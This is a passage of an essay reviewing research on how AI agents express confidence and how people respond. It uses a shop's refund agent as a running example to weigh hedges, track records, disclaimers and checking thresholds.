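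The comparison slightly favors the constant, since nobody knew the success rates before the experiment. But a shop that has checked a few hundred past decisions knows roughly how often its agent is right. Rabanser and colleagues propose studying whether people would calibrate their trust better if they saw measured rates like these instead of the agent's own statements.

The shop can also calculate a separate average for each kind of claim. Suppose its agent gets 98% of simple returns right but only 75% of claims about faulty goods. Stating the relevant figure will distinguish the two groups, even if the agent has no insight into any particular claim. The customer with the boots would learn that her claim is one of the harder kinds.

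Training can teach an agent to do something similar by itself. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) trained a small model in text-based games and a simulated web shop, rewarding it when its stated confidence matched the outcome. On recorded attempts, its AUROC rose from 0.46–0.58 to 0.68–0.85. In live play in one of the games, its ECE fell from 0.42 to below 0.12.

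Some of this improvement is less impressive than it looks. In two of the three settings, a formula that used only the number of steps and the length of the output predicted failure at least as well, because long attempts tend to fail. The trained agent mostly learned which tasks were hard, and was much less able to tell a successful attempt from a failed one at the same task, so its confidence worked largely like a track record for each type of task.

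### What experience means for software

Experience improves a person's skill and is also evidence of it, but for an AI agent it is mainly evidence. A refund agent that has decided 100,000 claims is no better at deciding them than it was on its first day, unless someone has used the results to train it or given it access to them.

Barkan and colleagues offered models nine programming contracts in a row and let them see earlier contracts and their outcomes. Each contract paid a dollar for success and cost a dollar for failure, and the researchers chose contracts so that each model could complete about half. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to decline more often and was accepting about half by the fifth contract, while GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly as many as before. Sonnet earned more because it had become more cautious, but it was no better at recognising which contracts it could complete.

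Copies of an agent can share a track record. A thousand shops running the same model with the same instructions and tools could build up in a day a record that would take a human clerk years, and a shop that installed the agent tomorrow could use it. The copies also share weaknesses, so if one of them misreads a certain kind of receipt, the others probably do too. Using a different company's model only partly solves this. Sánchez found that the six models tended to fail on the same questions, though the strength of this tendency depended on how the answers were marked.

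An agent's past record can stop being a guide to its reliability after an update. Rabanser and colleagues note that updates may change an agent's reliability in ways that don't show up in its accuracy, and that even small changes to its instructions can alter its behaviour. On GAIA, Claude Opus 4.5 was well calibrated, while Opus 4.7 was consistently underconfident. If a shop has staff review every decision below 80% confidence, such an update could send them many correct decisions, even though the agent had become no less accurate.

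A new record takes time to build. Even if the updated agent gets its first 100 claims right, it could still have an error rate of 3%, since an agent with that rate would get 100 in a row right about once in 20 tries. The shop can speed things up by running the new version on last year's claims before it decides any real ones, which would be impractical with a new employee. This works best for claims that the agent can decide from the file, because if the new version would have asked the customer a different question, nobody knows what she would have answered.

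An agent's record may not apply to a new job, even if the agent hasn't changed. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of Large Language Model-Based Agents*, give the example of an agent trained to book flights on one airline's website, which may struggle with another's seat selection and payment pages. Even a small change can matter. In Sánchez's experiment, adding irrelevant documents to the same questions lowered the same models' accuracy by 4 to 18 percentage points. A refund agent's excellent record at a shop with tidy order files is therefore weak evidence of how well it will do at a shop where half the receipts are blurred photographs.

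## What do people do when an AI says how sure it is?

Even a perfectly calibrated confidence figure on the refund agent's letters would help customers only if they acted on it, by contesting the doubtful refusals and accepting the sound ones. In experiments, stated confidence usually changes how much people trust an AI's answer. It has less effect on what they do with the answer, and their final decisions don't always improve.

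*Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) separates trust from reliance. Trust is a willingness to be vulnerable because one expects somebody to act well. Reliance is an action, such as accepting an answer or handing over a task. To save time, people may rely on a system they don't much trust. The customer with the boots may distrust her letter and still never get round to appealing.

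### Hedged answers to medical questions

In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 404 Americans eight difficult yes-or-no questions about medicine. One group had no AI. The other three saw lightly edited answers from Microsoft's search chatbot, attributed to a fictional "AI system A". Half of these answers were wrong. Everyone could search the web.

One of the groups with AI saw plain answers. In another, half the answers began with a first-person hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me". In the last group, half began with an impersonal hedge, such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". The researchers placed the hedges at random, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than a plain one.

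| | Plain answers | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the same answer as the AI | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
| Answered correctly | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |
| Confidence in the AI's answers (1 to 5) | 3.95 | 3.66 | 3.80 | – |
| Belief that the AI is trustworthy (1 to 5) | 3.90 | 3.86 | 4.00 | – |
| Willingness to use the AI (1 to 5) | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 | – |

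First-person hedges made people agree with the AI less often and answer correctly more often. Impersonal hedges had smaller effects in the same direction, but these were not statistically significant. People who saw first-person hedges were less willing to use the system, but they rated its trustworthiness about the same as everyone else. A questionnaire about trustworthiness alone would not have shown the change in their behaviour.

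The improvement came from questions that the AI got wrong. On these, people who saw plain answers were right only 33% of the time, compared with 65% for people who had no AI. In the group with first-person hedges, people were right 52% of the time when the AI hedged its wrong answer and 44% of the time when it didn't. They may have beaten the plain-answer group even on unhedged answers because seeing some hedges made them warier of the rest. If so, the hedges worked partly as a signal about single answers and partly as a general warning about the system. This breakdown was exploratory, and its estimates are imprecise.

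Hedges also led some people to search the internet themselves. In the first-person group, the share who said they had done so was 23% for plain answers and 34% for hedged ones. But 93% of the people without AI had searched, and they were the most accurate group and the fastest. The hedges recovered most of the accuracy that people lost by having the AI, but this AI was right only half the time.

When asked why the system hedged, 102 of the 186 people who saw hedges said it couldn't answer that particular question. A few suspected the hedge was meant to avoid liability. The refund customer might be quicker to suspect this because she knows the shop has money at stake.

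### When the signal is wrong

Random hedges made people more accurate because half of the AI's answers were wrong, which made almost any reason to doubt the AI useful. With an AI that was right more often, the same hedges would do harm.

The figures from Kim and colleagues allow a rough estimate of where the balance lies. In the first-person group, a hedge on a right answer lowered people's accuracy from 92.2% to 89.2%, a loss of 3.0 percentage points. A hedge on a wrong answer raised it from 43.6% to 52.0%, a gain of 8.4 points. If the AI is right in a share p of cases and hedges at random, each hedge changes people's accuracy on average by:

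8.4 × (1 − p) − 3.0 × p

This is zero when p is about 0.74. For impersonal hedges, the loss was 11.7 points and the gain 15.2, so the net effect is zero when p is about 0.57. If the refund agent were right 97% of the time and hedged at random, a first-person hedge would make customers' judgements about 2.7 points less accurate, and an impersonal one nearly 11 points less. This assumes that people would respond to a good system as they did to a poor one, which they might not do for long. Even so, a test on a system that is wrong half the time can't justify adding hedges to one that is usually right.

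Overconfident signals can affect people even after they stop using the system. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026) summarises a randomised experiment by Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) in which people's confidence in their own judgement moved towards the confidence an AI expressed. Those who had worked with a highly confident AI remained more confident after it was gone. Immediate feedback on their answers reduced the effect but didn't remove it. A clerk who works beside a refund agent that always states 95% confidence might therefore become too sure of the decisions she makes without it.

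### The wording and length of an answer

A language model assigns probabilities to the words it might produce next. The probability it gives its chosen answer is often a fair guide to whether the answer is right, but the reader normally sees only the text. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how much of this information fails to reach the reader.

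In the first experiment, 122 people read answers with explanations by GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o, all now old models. Each person judged 40 questions, estimating the chance that each answer was right. The models' hidden probabilities distinguished right from wrong answers fairly well, with an AUROC between 0.75 and 0.78. The readers' estimates scored between 0.59 and 0.60, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. Readers also tended to overestimate the models' accuracy.

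In the second experiment, with 179 people, the model wrote that it was "sure", "somewhat sure" or "not sure", and gave a long explanation, a short one or none. People gave higher estimates when the model expressed more confidence, as one would hope. But they also gave higher estimates when the explanation was longer, although longer explanations didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their AUROC, which measures how well they could tell them apart, was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, a difference well within chance.

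The refund agent can write four paragraphs of reasons as easily as one line. If customers respond as these readers did, the longer explanation will make them more confident in the agent's refusals, whether or not they are right.

Steyvers and colleagues then estimated what would happen if the wording always matched the model's hidden probability. They kept only the ratings where it happened to match, such as "not sure" on an answer the model gave a low probability. In this selection, people's estimates were better calibrated and better separated right answers from wrong ones. No participant used a system that matched its words to its confidence every time, so the result doesn't show how people would treat one after getting used to it.

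Small differences in wording may matter a great deal. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports how often people relied on an answer in a trivia task, depending on the phrase that introduced it:

| Phrase | Relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I'm pretty certain it's" | 80% |
| "I'm completely sure it's" | 92% |

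Every percentage in the full list is a multiple of four, so each phrase was probably judged about 25 times. With so few judgements, chance could easily explain the gap between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure", but not the gap between the top and bottom of the table.

The 4% reliance in the trivia task is hard to reconcile with the medical experiment, where people agreed with 73% of the answers that carried a first-person hedge. Agreement isn't quite the same as reliance, since people can reach the AI's answer on their own. But the main reason may be that the trivia task used no real model output, so people had little to go on except the phrase. In the medical experiment, a fluent answer with links to sources followed the hedge. If so, a hedge has much less effect when a persuasive paragraph follows it, and a shop that wants customers to notice its agent's doubts should keep the rest of the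 letter short.

### Why better trust may not mean better decisions

A numerical score avoids the trouble with words. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020), 72 people used eight facts from census data, such as age, occupation and years of education, to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. After 20 practice rounds, they judged 40 cases, gaining five cents for each correct answer and losing two cents for each mistake.

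Participants first made their own prediction, then chose whether to keep it or use the AI's. Half of them also saw a well-calibrated estimate of how often the model was correct for similar people, such as eight times out of ten.

People used the AI's confidence scores sensibly. When its confidence was above 80%, people who could see the scores chose the AI's prediction significantly more often than those who couldn't. At lower confidence, the two groups differed little. People without scores relied on the AI about equally at every confidence level, because they couldn't tell its strong predictions from its weak ones.

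Yet the confidence scores didn't make the final answers significantly more accurate. On their own, the participants were right 65% of the time and the AI 75%. The participants were also less accurate than the AI at every level of AI confidence, since the cases that were hard for the AI were hard for them too. They therefore had no better answers to replace the AI's low-confidence ones, and they usually agreed with its high-confidence answers already, so they had little to gain from trusting those more.

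Steyvers and colleagues found the same thing with multiple-choice questions. People chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Matching the wording to the model's confidence helped people recognise doubtful answers but didn't help them find the correct answer.

A confidence signal therefore improves a decision only if someone can do better than the AI on the cases it marks as doubtful. The refund agent is 54% confident in 200 of its decisions and gets 108 of them right. If the shop's staff would get only half of these claims right by reading the same file, letting them decide would reduce the number of correct decisions to 100. If staff can ask for a photograph of the sole and then get 90% right, they will decide 180 correctly.

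The customer is in a better position than most of these participants because she knows things the agent doesn't, such as when she bought the boots and whether she wore them up a mountain. But she wants the refund, so the shop can't simply take her word for it.

In a follow-up with nine participants, Zhang and colleagues replaced the confidence score with a chart showing how each fact about a person had affected the AI's prediction. The chart didn't help participants judge when to trust the AI. The sample is too small to be conclusive, but the result gives little support to the idea that an explanation can replace a confidence score.

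### When the AI can act without asking

Most of these experiments tested AI advice that people could accept or reject. But an agent often acts before anyone sees its decision, so people have to decide in advance whether to let it act.

Zhang and colleagues tested a simple version of this choice with 72 participants. Half had to decide whether to hand a case over to the AI without seeing its prediction. Confidence scores guided their decisions about as well as those of participants who could see the prediction. This is encouraging for users who delegate work, although each combination of conditions had only nine people.

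In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) studied delegation by running two quiz tournaments in which 23 experienced players formed teams with 16 AI agents. In one part of the game, a moderator read out clues that got progressively easier, and any player, human or AI, could interrupt with an answer. A team that interrupted with a wrong answer lost five points and its chance to answer. The agents could interrupt without permission, but a team could mute an agent for the rest of the game.

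One question began by describing a figure with a large head and a multicoloured top hat. An agent interrupted at once to answer "Willy Wonka", with 90% confidence. The correct answer was Christ, and the agent's team asked to mute it immediately.

The researchers estimate that muting raised the scores of eight of the nine teams. These teams got 79% of the gain that perfect foresight would have given them. However, 73% of the decisions to mute came too late, when the agent might already have lost the team points. Another 18% came too early, by about ten questions on average in a game of twenty. The strongest predictor of muting was the agent's recent accuracy, so teams were in effect keeping a track record for each agent and acting on it.

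In another part of the game, the agents only gave advice. Each team agreed on an answer, saw two agents' answers, each with a confidence score and an explanation, and then made a final choice. The teams' first answers were right 43% of the time, and their final answers 82%. Choosing one of the two agents' answers at random would have been right 59% of the time.

The teams owed little of this success to the confidence scores. When they revised an answer, they cited agreement between the agents as the reason in 55% of cases, their own knowledge in 35% and confidence scores in only 2%. Decisions that did follow the scores were right only 52% of the time. One question asked for the element midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table. One agent answered carbon with 93% confidence, and the other correctly answered nitrogen with 87%. Different developers had built the agents, and nothing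 ensured that 93% from one meant a better chance of being right than 87% from the other. A customer who receives letters from two shops' agents would have the same difficulty comparing their confidence figures.

These players were experts who were enjoying themselves, and the organisers chose questions that exploit AI's known weaknesses, so the numbers won't apply directly to offices or shops. The tournament also can't show what caused the teams' choices, because nobody varied the confidence scores at random.

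People also rely on agents differently when the interface adds friction or lets them delegate only some of the steps, according to work cited by Ibrahim and colleagues that includes *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025). A person using a chatbot judges one answer at a time, but a person using an agent may also have to judge a plan before seeing its results.

### How quickly do people learn to discount a bad signal?

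The quiz teams quickly got better at choosing between their two agents. When the agents disagreed and one was right, teams picked the right one 27% of the time at first and 75% of the time after a few rounds over a couple of hours. The players knew the subject, saw the agents' answers repeatedly, and found out from the score whether they had chosen well.

People without that feedback may not learn at all. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, showed 418 people in Britain an AI's predictions about whether 15 skin lesions were melanomas. Each prediction came with a reliability score and a map of the parts of the image that had influenced it. Participants rated their trust in each prediction and estimated its accuracy, with a bonus for the best estimates.

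Beforehand, the researchers had told five groups different things about the system. One group saw no example predictions, while others saw confident examples, unconfident ones or both. The fifth group also learned that rotating, blurring or brightening a picture could greatly change the prediction, even though the lesion was the same.

The warning had a small effect. It changed people's ratings of individual predictions in some comparisons with the group that saw no examples, but it didn't reliably change their general trust in the system. Whether the examples showed the AI at its best or worst made no difference. Which of the five groups people were in explained only about 3% of the variation in how closely their ratings of the predictions matched the AI's performance.

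The match also didn't improve over the 15 cases. Ventura and colleagues had expected it to, but the participants never found out which predictions were right, so it is hard to see how they could have learned. These outcomes are all ratings. Nobody in the experiment had to decide whether to see a doctor, and a warning might affect that decision more or less than it affects a rating on a slider.

Feedback is scarce outside experiments too. People who accept an AI's answer without checking it usually don't find out if it was wrong. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (Biswas, 2026) makes this assumption in a computer simulation of how reliance spreads. In the simulation, people who see their peers skip the checks start skipping them too, and so lose their best source of information about the AI. Real people may behave differently, but the shop's customers fit the starting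 assumption well. A customer who believes a wrong refusal never learns that the AI's "95% sure" was worthless, though staff who handle the appeals could learn this within weeks.

Seeing a machine fail doesn't always make people rely on it less. In an experiment Robinette and colleagues published in 2016, people followed a robot's directions in an emergency, although some of them had just seen it perform badly. By contrast, the quiz team muted its agent after a single absurd answer. Perhaps this is because the quiz players could answer the questions themselves and had time to discuss them, while someone escaping a building has little time to work out an alternative. If so, people will be worst at discounting a bad signal when they feel they have no other information.

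### Who checks?

People differ greatly in whether they check an AI's answer. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, gave 199 people six factual questions, such as which country has the most forest per person. A chatbot's answer appeared beside each question and was right half the time. People could check it using a web search button or any other source, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

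Some participants checked everything and others checked nothing. Their general trust in chatbots explained who checked better than the properties of the answers did. But the researchers measured this trust after the task, so using the chatbot may have influenced it. If the finding holds, a confidence signal on a letter is unlikely to affect either group, since people who always check don't need it and people who never check may ignore it.

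The chatbot's style also mattered. For half the participants, it answered in a neutral tone. For the others, it gave the same information but opened with "Amazing question!", used emojis throughout and ended with a friendly offer of further help. When the chatbot was wrong, people agreed with the friendly version more often than with the neutral one. Friendliness seems to have had some of the same effect as a statement of confidence. So if a refund agent writes "I'm only 60% sure" in a warm and sympathetic letter, the tone may weaken the warning.

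Knowing more about the subject doesn't seem to help much. Steyvers and colleagues compared people who expected to get more than half the questions on a topic right with people who expected to do worse. The more confident group was no better calibrated, and its slightly higher AUROC (0.60 against 0.58) could easily be due to chance. However, participants rated their own knowledge, and hardly any were real experts.

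Believing that you are an expert can even do harm. According to Koch, an experiment by He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023) with 249 people found that those who overestimated their own ability tended to reject good advice from an AI. In the quiz tournaments, one of the strongest teams took too little advice and one of the weakest took too much, while teams in the middle struck the best balance. With only nine teams, this pattern could be due to chance. But even these experienced players were swayed by an agent that agreed with them. When one agent repeated a team's wrong answer and the other gave the right one, the team failed to switch 64.5% of the time.

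Knowing about chatbots may help people more than knowing the subject. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, people who knew more about AI and chatbots did better when the chatbot was wrong. People who consulted another AI were also more accurate, but those who did ordinary web searches were not. Web pages contradict each other on the experiment's six questions, which may be why searching helped so little.

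### Users and bystanders

The participants in all these experiments were users, or played the part of one. An AI helped them answer a question, and they could give a different answer if they doubted the AI. The customer with the boots didn't ask for the agent's help and can't overrule it. She can only appeal, which takes effort and may fail, so she is less likely to act on her doubts than someone who can just choose another answer.

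Her motives are also different. Most participants were paid a little extra, or won points, for being right, whereas she gains from a refund whether or not she is entitled to it. A statement of 60% confidence might lead her to contest a refusal she knows is correct. She also sees only one letter, without the practice rounds in which participants learned what to expect from the AI.

The experiments with automated vehicles did test bystanders, and some of them also responded to signals in unhelpful ways. For example, some pedestrians walked out when a car's light wrongly indicated that it was giving way. But a pedestrian discovers that mistake within seconds, whereas someone who believes a letter that is wrong may never find out.

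A shop could test fairly cheaply how its own customers respond to confidence figures. It could print accurate figures on a random half of its agent's refusals, have staff recheck all the refusals, and compare appeals between the two halves. The figures would be useful if the extra appeals were mostly against refusals that staff had found to be wrong. A rise in appeals alone would not be enough, because hedges added at random might also cause one.

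## What should a signal say, to whom and when?

A customer who reads that the refusal she received is 80% likely to be correct still has to decide whether to appeal. Whether 80% is high enough for her to accept the refusal depends on how much trouble an appeal is and how much money is at stake. A designer should therefore start with the decision the reader faces, then choose the wording of the signal.

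### When checking pays

Suppose an agent succeeds at a task with probability p. Somebody can check the result at a cost c, and the check catches every failure. A failure that nobody catches costs L. Checking costs c every time, while not checking costs (1 − p) × L on average. Checking is cheaper when

c < (1 − p) × L

which rearranges to

p < 1 − c ÷ L

In this example, an AI agent makes 100 refund decisions and gets 90 right. Checking a decision takes $5 of staff time, and an uncaught mistake costs the shop and the customer a combined $200. Staff should therefore check any decision whose chance of being right is below a threshold of 1 − 5 ÷ 200, or 97.5%. The table shows what staff would do if they believed each signal, and the average cost of doing so.

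| Signal | Decisions checked | Cost of checking | Cost of missed mistakes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | All 100 | $500 | $0 | $500 |
| 99% for 60 decisions, 76.5% for 40 (both accurate) | 40 | $200 | $120 | $320 |
| 95% for 60 decisions, 82.5% for 40 (both accurate) | All 100 | $500 | $0 | $500 |
| 99% for everything (wrong) | None | $0 | $2,000 | $2,000 |

With no signal, staff know only that the agent is right 90% of the time. That is below the 97.5% threshold, so they should check every decision. The second signal saves $180 because it lets them skip checking 60 decisions. The third is also perfectly calibrated and correctly shows which decisions are riskier, but both of its figures are below the threshold, so staff still check every decision and save nothing.

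A signal has value only if it changes what someone does, but the change can be for the worse. The last signal in the table leads staff to stop checking and costs $1,500 more than no signal.

A signal's usefulness also depends on what a mistake costs. If a mistake cost only $20, the threshold would be 75%, and staff should not check even the decisions marked 76.5%. If it cost $1,000, the threshold would be 99.5%, and staff should check even those marked 99%.

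Real checks also miss some failures. If a check catches only a share d of failures, it is worth making when p < 1 − c ÷ (d × L). The customer's appeal is a check of this kind. Suppose her boots cost $160 and an appeal would take an hour that she values at $20. If the shop corrects every wrong refusal on appeal, she should appeal whenever the refusal is less than 87.5% likely to be right. If it corrects only half of them, her threshold falls to 75%, and she should no longer contest a refusal that the letter says is 80% likely to be right. If the shop never reverses a refusal, she shouldn't appeal, whatever likelihood the letter gives.

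### What users and bystanders can do with a signal

A user can usually check the agent's work, run the task again or take it over, but a bystander can often only keep her distance, ask for a human or refuse to deal with the agent.

| Signal | Use to the user | Use to a bystander |
|---|---|---|
| Status ("an automated system wrote this") | Little, if she set the agent up herself | She can ask for a human, or stop relying on gestures that only a human would understand |
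| Track record ("75% right on claims about faulty goods") | She can decide which tasks to give the agent and how much of its work to check | She can judge whether claims like hers are worth contesting, if she has time to read it |
| Confidence ("55% sure of this decision") | She can pick out the results to check | She can decide whether to contest this decision, if someone will reconsider it |

The best way to protect a bystander may be to give the signal to the user. Suppose that, of the $200 a mistake costs, the customer loses $160 and the shop loses $40 in complaints and lost business. If the shop counts only its own loss, it will check a decision only when the agent's chance of being right is below 87.5%. With no signal it will check nothing, because its agent is right 90% of the time, and its customers will lose $1,600 on every 100 decisions. If the shop's staff see the signal that separates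 60 decisions at 99% from 40 at 76.5%, the shop saves money by checking the 40. Staff will then catch about nine of the ten mistakes, without customers having to see the signal.

A confidence signal is of little use to a pedestrian at the roadside because her threshold for relying on it is so high. A second of her time is worth perhaps half a cent, and being hit could easily cost her the equivalent of $5 million. By the rule above, she should look unless the chance that the car will fail to stop is below one in a billion. No display could truthfully show a risk that low, so she should look whether or not the car has one.

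A status signal is most useful when attached to each action. Fin, a customer-service agent from the software company Intercom, puts an "AI" badge on every message it writes, according to Shape of AI, a catalogue of interface designs. Unlike a single notice at the top of the chat, the badges let a customer scroll back after a human takes over and see which promises came from a person.

### Numbers, words and symbols

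A number suits readers with different amounts at stake, because each can compare it with their own threshold. A warning triangle or the phrase "low confidence" relies on a threshold that someone else chose. That isn't a problem for staff who all follow the same rule. In the example, a red flag on the 40 doubtful decisions would be as informative to them as the percentages, and faster to read.

People may not apply sensible thresholds to numbers, however. Sheidlower, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates*, asked 101 people to judge whether robots would succeed at 16 tasks, mostly kitchen chores such as moving a bottle of tea to the fridge. For each task, participants saw success rates, descriptions of typical failures, both or neither, and then watched a video of the robot's attempt. When they were most confident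 that the robot would succeed, the displayed success rate averaged only about 76%. One participant wrote that anything below 70% "felt iffy". That threshold may be reasonable for kitchen chores, but staff who applied it to the refunds would miss nearly every mistake.

A message can contain an instruction to the reader instead of a description of the agent. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a May 2025 survey of 1,503 Americans in which people highlighted the words they found helpful or unhelpful in sample notices. Four people liked "Verify the results" for every one who disliked it, compared with 1.5 for "but AI can make mistakes".

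People may like an instruction and still not follow it. Several of the researchers also work for Google, which has its own reasons to prefer notices that people like. But some respondents complained that nobody had explained how to check. The refund letter could avoid this by giving specific instructions: "We took your purchase date to be 3 March. If your receipt says otherwise, reply with a photo of it."

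Rabanser and colleagues call for user studies that compare percentages, labels (such as high, medium and low) and behaviour such as asking a clarifying question. Behaviour has an advantage for bystanders, since a customer who is asked for a photograph of the sole doesn't need to interpret anything, and her answer may remove the doubt.

### One label for the agent or one for each kind of task?

If the shop labels its agent "90% accurate", the label doesn't help staff, because they already assume that rate. But if the 60 decisions at 99% accuracy are all simple returns and the 40 at 76.5% are all claims about faulty goods, the shop can get the whole $180 saving by printing the measured rate for each kind of claim. It doesn't have to rely on the agent to tell which of its own decisions are wrong, which current agents often do poorly.

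Warnings also seem to work better when they are specific. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviewed experiments on whether people notice false information from AI systems. It found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects, and that telling people where a system tends to fail looked more promising. In one set of experiments, by Cabrera and colleagues, such descriptions helped people catch errors and rely on the AI more appropriately in three kinds of task.

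The evidence for specific warnings is still thin. Blanchard and colleagues point out that no study in their review compared a risky subject with a safer one. Nobody has shown, for example, that people who see a warning about medical answers check those answers more carefully than answers about opening hours.

People seem to want this information. When Kelley and colleagues asked respondents what else they would like to know, one wrote, "What categories are more reliable? What % of errors are found?"

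Categories can be too narrow to give a reliable error rate, though. If the shop gave ski boots their own label after only 20 decisions, all correct, the true error rate could still be almost 14%. A broader category would give a more dependable figure, but it would be less relevant to ski boots.

### Do people stop noticing constant warnings?

Many chatbots display a permanent notice that AI can make mistakes. *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* (Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, 2026) tested one in a randomised trial with 186 medical students. The students read three ambiguous cases and chose between two diagnoses for each. They then saw feedback, attributed to ChatGPT, in favour of the diagnosis they had not chosen, and could change their answer. One group also saw a prominent notice: "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info."

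Students changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time with the notice and 15.3% without it. The trial was too small to rule out a fairly large effect in either direction. These students were also sceptical to begin with, giving the advice only about half the weight that people gave advisers in earlier experiments. The notice might have more effect on people who trust the advice, since it can't do much to people who already distrust it.

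*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) is more favourable to standing notices. It compared three ways to make people more careful with a language model's advice. On questions from the American law school admission test, a disclaimer that stayed on the screen did most to help people accept good advice and reject bad advice, and it didn't slow them down significantly. Highlighting the words the model was unsure of, or removing its direct answers, reduced overreliance but took people longer. A notice that works during an experiment may still stop working after months of daily use.

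Direct evidence that people stop seeing an AI notice that is always there is hard to find, though designers often assume that they do. *The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026) suggests that this happened in its survey of 52 people, who rated short advisory texts with a disclaimer at the top, at the end, in bold at the end, or missing. The disclaimer's position made no significant difference to how much people said it had influenced them. However, people gave an average influence rating of 3.12 out of 5 even when there was no disclaimer, so the question can't have measured the disclaimer's influence very well. Each person also saw only about ten texts, which is too few to show attention fading over weeks.

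One participant in Todkar's survey said the disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limitations, which increased their confidence in what it said. A customer might take "our system can make mistakes" as evidence that the shop is honest, and so accept the refusal more readily.

A standing notice may also have little effect because most people already know that AI makes mistakes. In the survey by Kelley and colleagues, 70% of respondents said that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes. Kelley and colleagues advise against repeating the notice with every answer, except perhaps for new users. Experience can also lead people to stop checking. One respondent had checked results at first but had come to trust them, which was sensible if the results really were good.

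Removing a notice may itself affect how much users trust an agent. Some companies have dropped the warning that their chatbots are not doctors. In O'Donnell's *AI companies have stopped warning you that their chatbots aren't doctors*, the MIT researcher Pat Pataranutaporn suggests that this may be a way to win more trust from users. A shop that removes a useless notice should therefore replace it with something more informative.

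Even a good signal can become less meaningful over time. Projects by IF expect this to happen to messages about an AI system's competence, and compare them to the padlock in a browser's address bar, which is now disappearing.

### Constant display or only when in doubt?

A warning should hold people's attention better if it appears only on doubtful decisions, because it then usually means they have something to do. The threshold rule also supports limiting warnings this way. If a decision is safely above the threshold, the reader should do the same thing whether its confidence is 98% or 99.5%, so she doesn't need the figure.

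People may treat the absence of a warning as permission not to check. Suppose the agent flags 40 of the 100 refund decisions, and staff leave the other 60 unchecked because they assume those are 99% reliable. If the true figures are 95% for the unflagged decisions and 82.5% for the flagged ones, three mistakes will get through. Together, those mistakes and the 40 checks cost $800. If the agent had flagged nothing and staff had checked everything, the cost would have been $500. A shop that uses warnings this way needs to keep checking a sample of the unflagged decisions.

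Status signals, by contrast, should always be on. If the shop labels only some of its automated letters, customers will assume a person wrote the rest.

Warnings can also come too late. Reimann, Hindriks and colleagues had 120 people order food from a robot waiter (*What Can You Say to a Robot?*, 2025). For one group, the robot began by explaining what it could do, warned that it might not understand everything and asked guests to repeat themselves if that happened. For another, it explained a problem only when one arose, for example by repeating the word it thought it had heard. For the third, it just apologised and asked again.

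Guests who heard about the limits first enjoyed the conversation more than those who only got apologies (3.9 against 3.3 out of 5), and were more willing to use the robot again. Their trust in its performance didn't differ significantly. Explaining problems as they arose made no significant difference to any of these ratings. The experiment measured what guests thought of the robot, so it can't show whether early warnings lead to better decisions. But it suggests that a robot can admit its limits at the start without putting people off.

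An early warning also leaves people more options. If the refund agent often misjudges claims about soles when it has no photograph, the shop should say so on the claim form. The customer can then attach a photograph before the agent decides, which is much easier than appealing afterwards.

### Robots that show what they cannot do

A robot that can't finish a job often just stops, and the people nearby can't tell what it was trying to do or how to help. In *Expressing Robot Incapability*, Kwon, Huang and Dragan (2018) designed movements that show what the robot is trying to do and why it can't.

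In one example, a robot grasps a cup too heavy for it to lift. The hand can't rise, but the rest of the arm can still move. Software searches for a smooth movement in which the elbow, shoulder and base move in the direction the hand would have gone, while the hand stays on the cup. The robot heaves its elbow upwards, lowers it, and repeats this twice. The same method makes it lean into a shelf it can't move or strain at a locked cabinet.

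Kwon and colleagues showed 120 people videos of a simulated robot attempting one of five impossible tasks. Half saw the new movements, and the rest saw an earlier approach in which the robot repeated the failed action. Of those who saw the new movements, 95% picked the right goal from a list of four, compared with 60% of those who saw the repeated failures. They were also better at identifying why the robot couldn't do the task. When people compared the two robots, they rated the one with the new movements as more trustworthy and were more willing to help it and work with it again.

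So a robot can gain trust by showing what it can't do, if it does so clearly. But this method covers only tasks where something stops the hand from moving. It can't show that the robot has failed to grip or see an object. The robot must also detect that it is stuck, and AI agents don't detect many of the failures that matter most.

Later work has looked for signals that don't require an arm. *Learning to Communicate Functional States with Nonverbal Expressions for Improved Human-Robot Collaboration* (2024) used an algorithm to learn which expressions best convey that a robot is stuck, making progress or finished, and tested them with 24 people and two mobile robots.

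The refund agent can say in words what it was trying to do and what stopped it, which Kwon's robot shows with its elbow. For example, it can write "I tried to work out whether the sole was faulty, but your photo shows only the top of the boot", and the customer can see at once which photograph to send. From "I can't decide this claim", the customer would learn only that the agent had stopped.

### Measured reliability or the agent's own estimate?

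Rabanser and colleagues propose testing whether people judge an agent better from its measured reliability than from its own statements of confidence. The robot study by Sheidlower and colleagues comes close to that test. For some tasks, participants saw the robot's record on a similar task, such as four successes in five attempts. For others, they saw what they believed was the robot's own estimate for the current task, and for the rest they saw both or neither.

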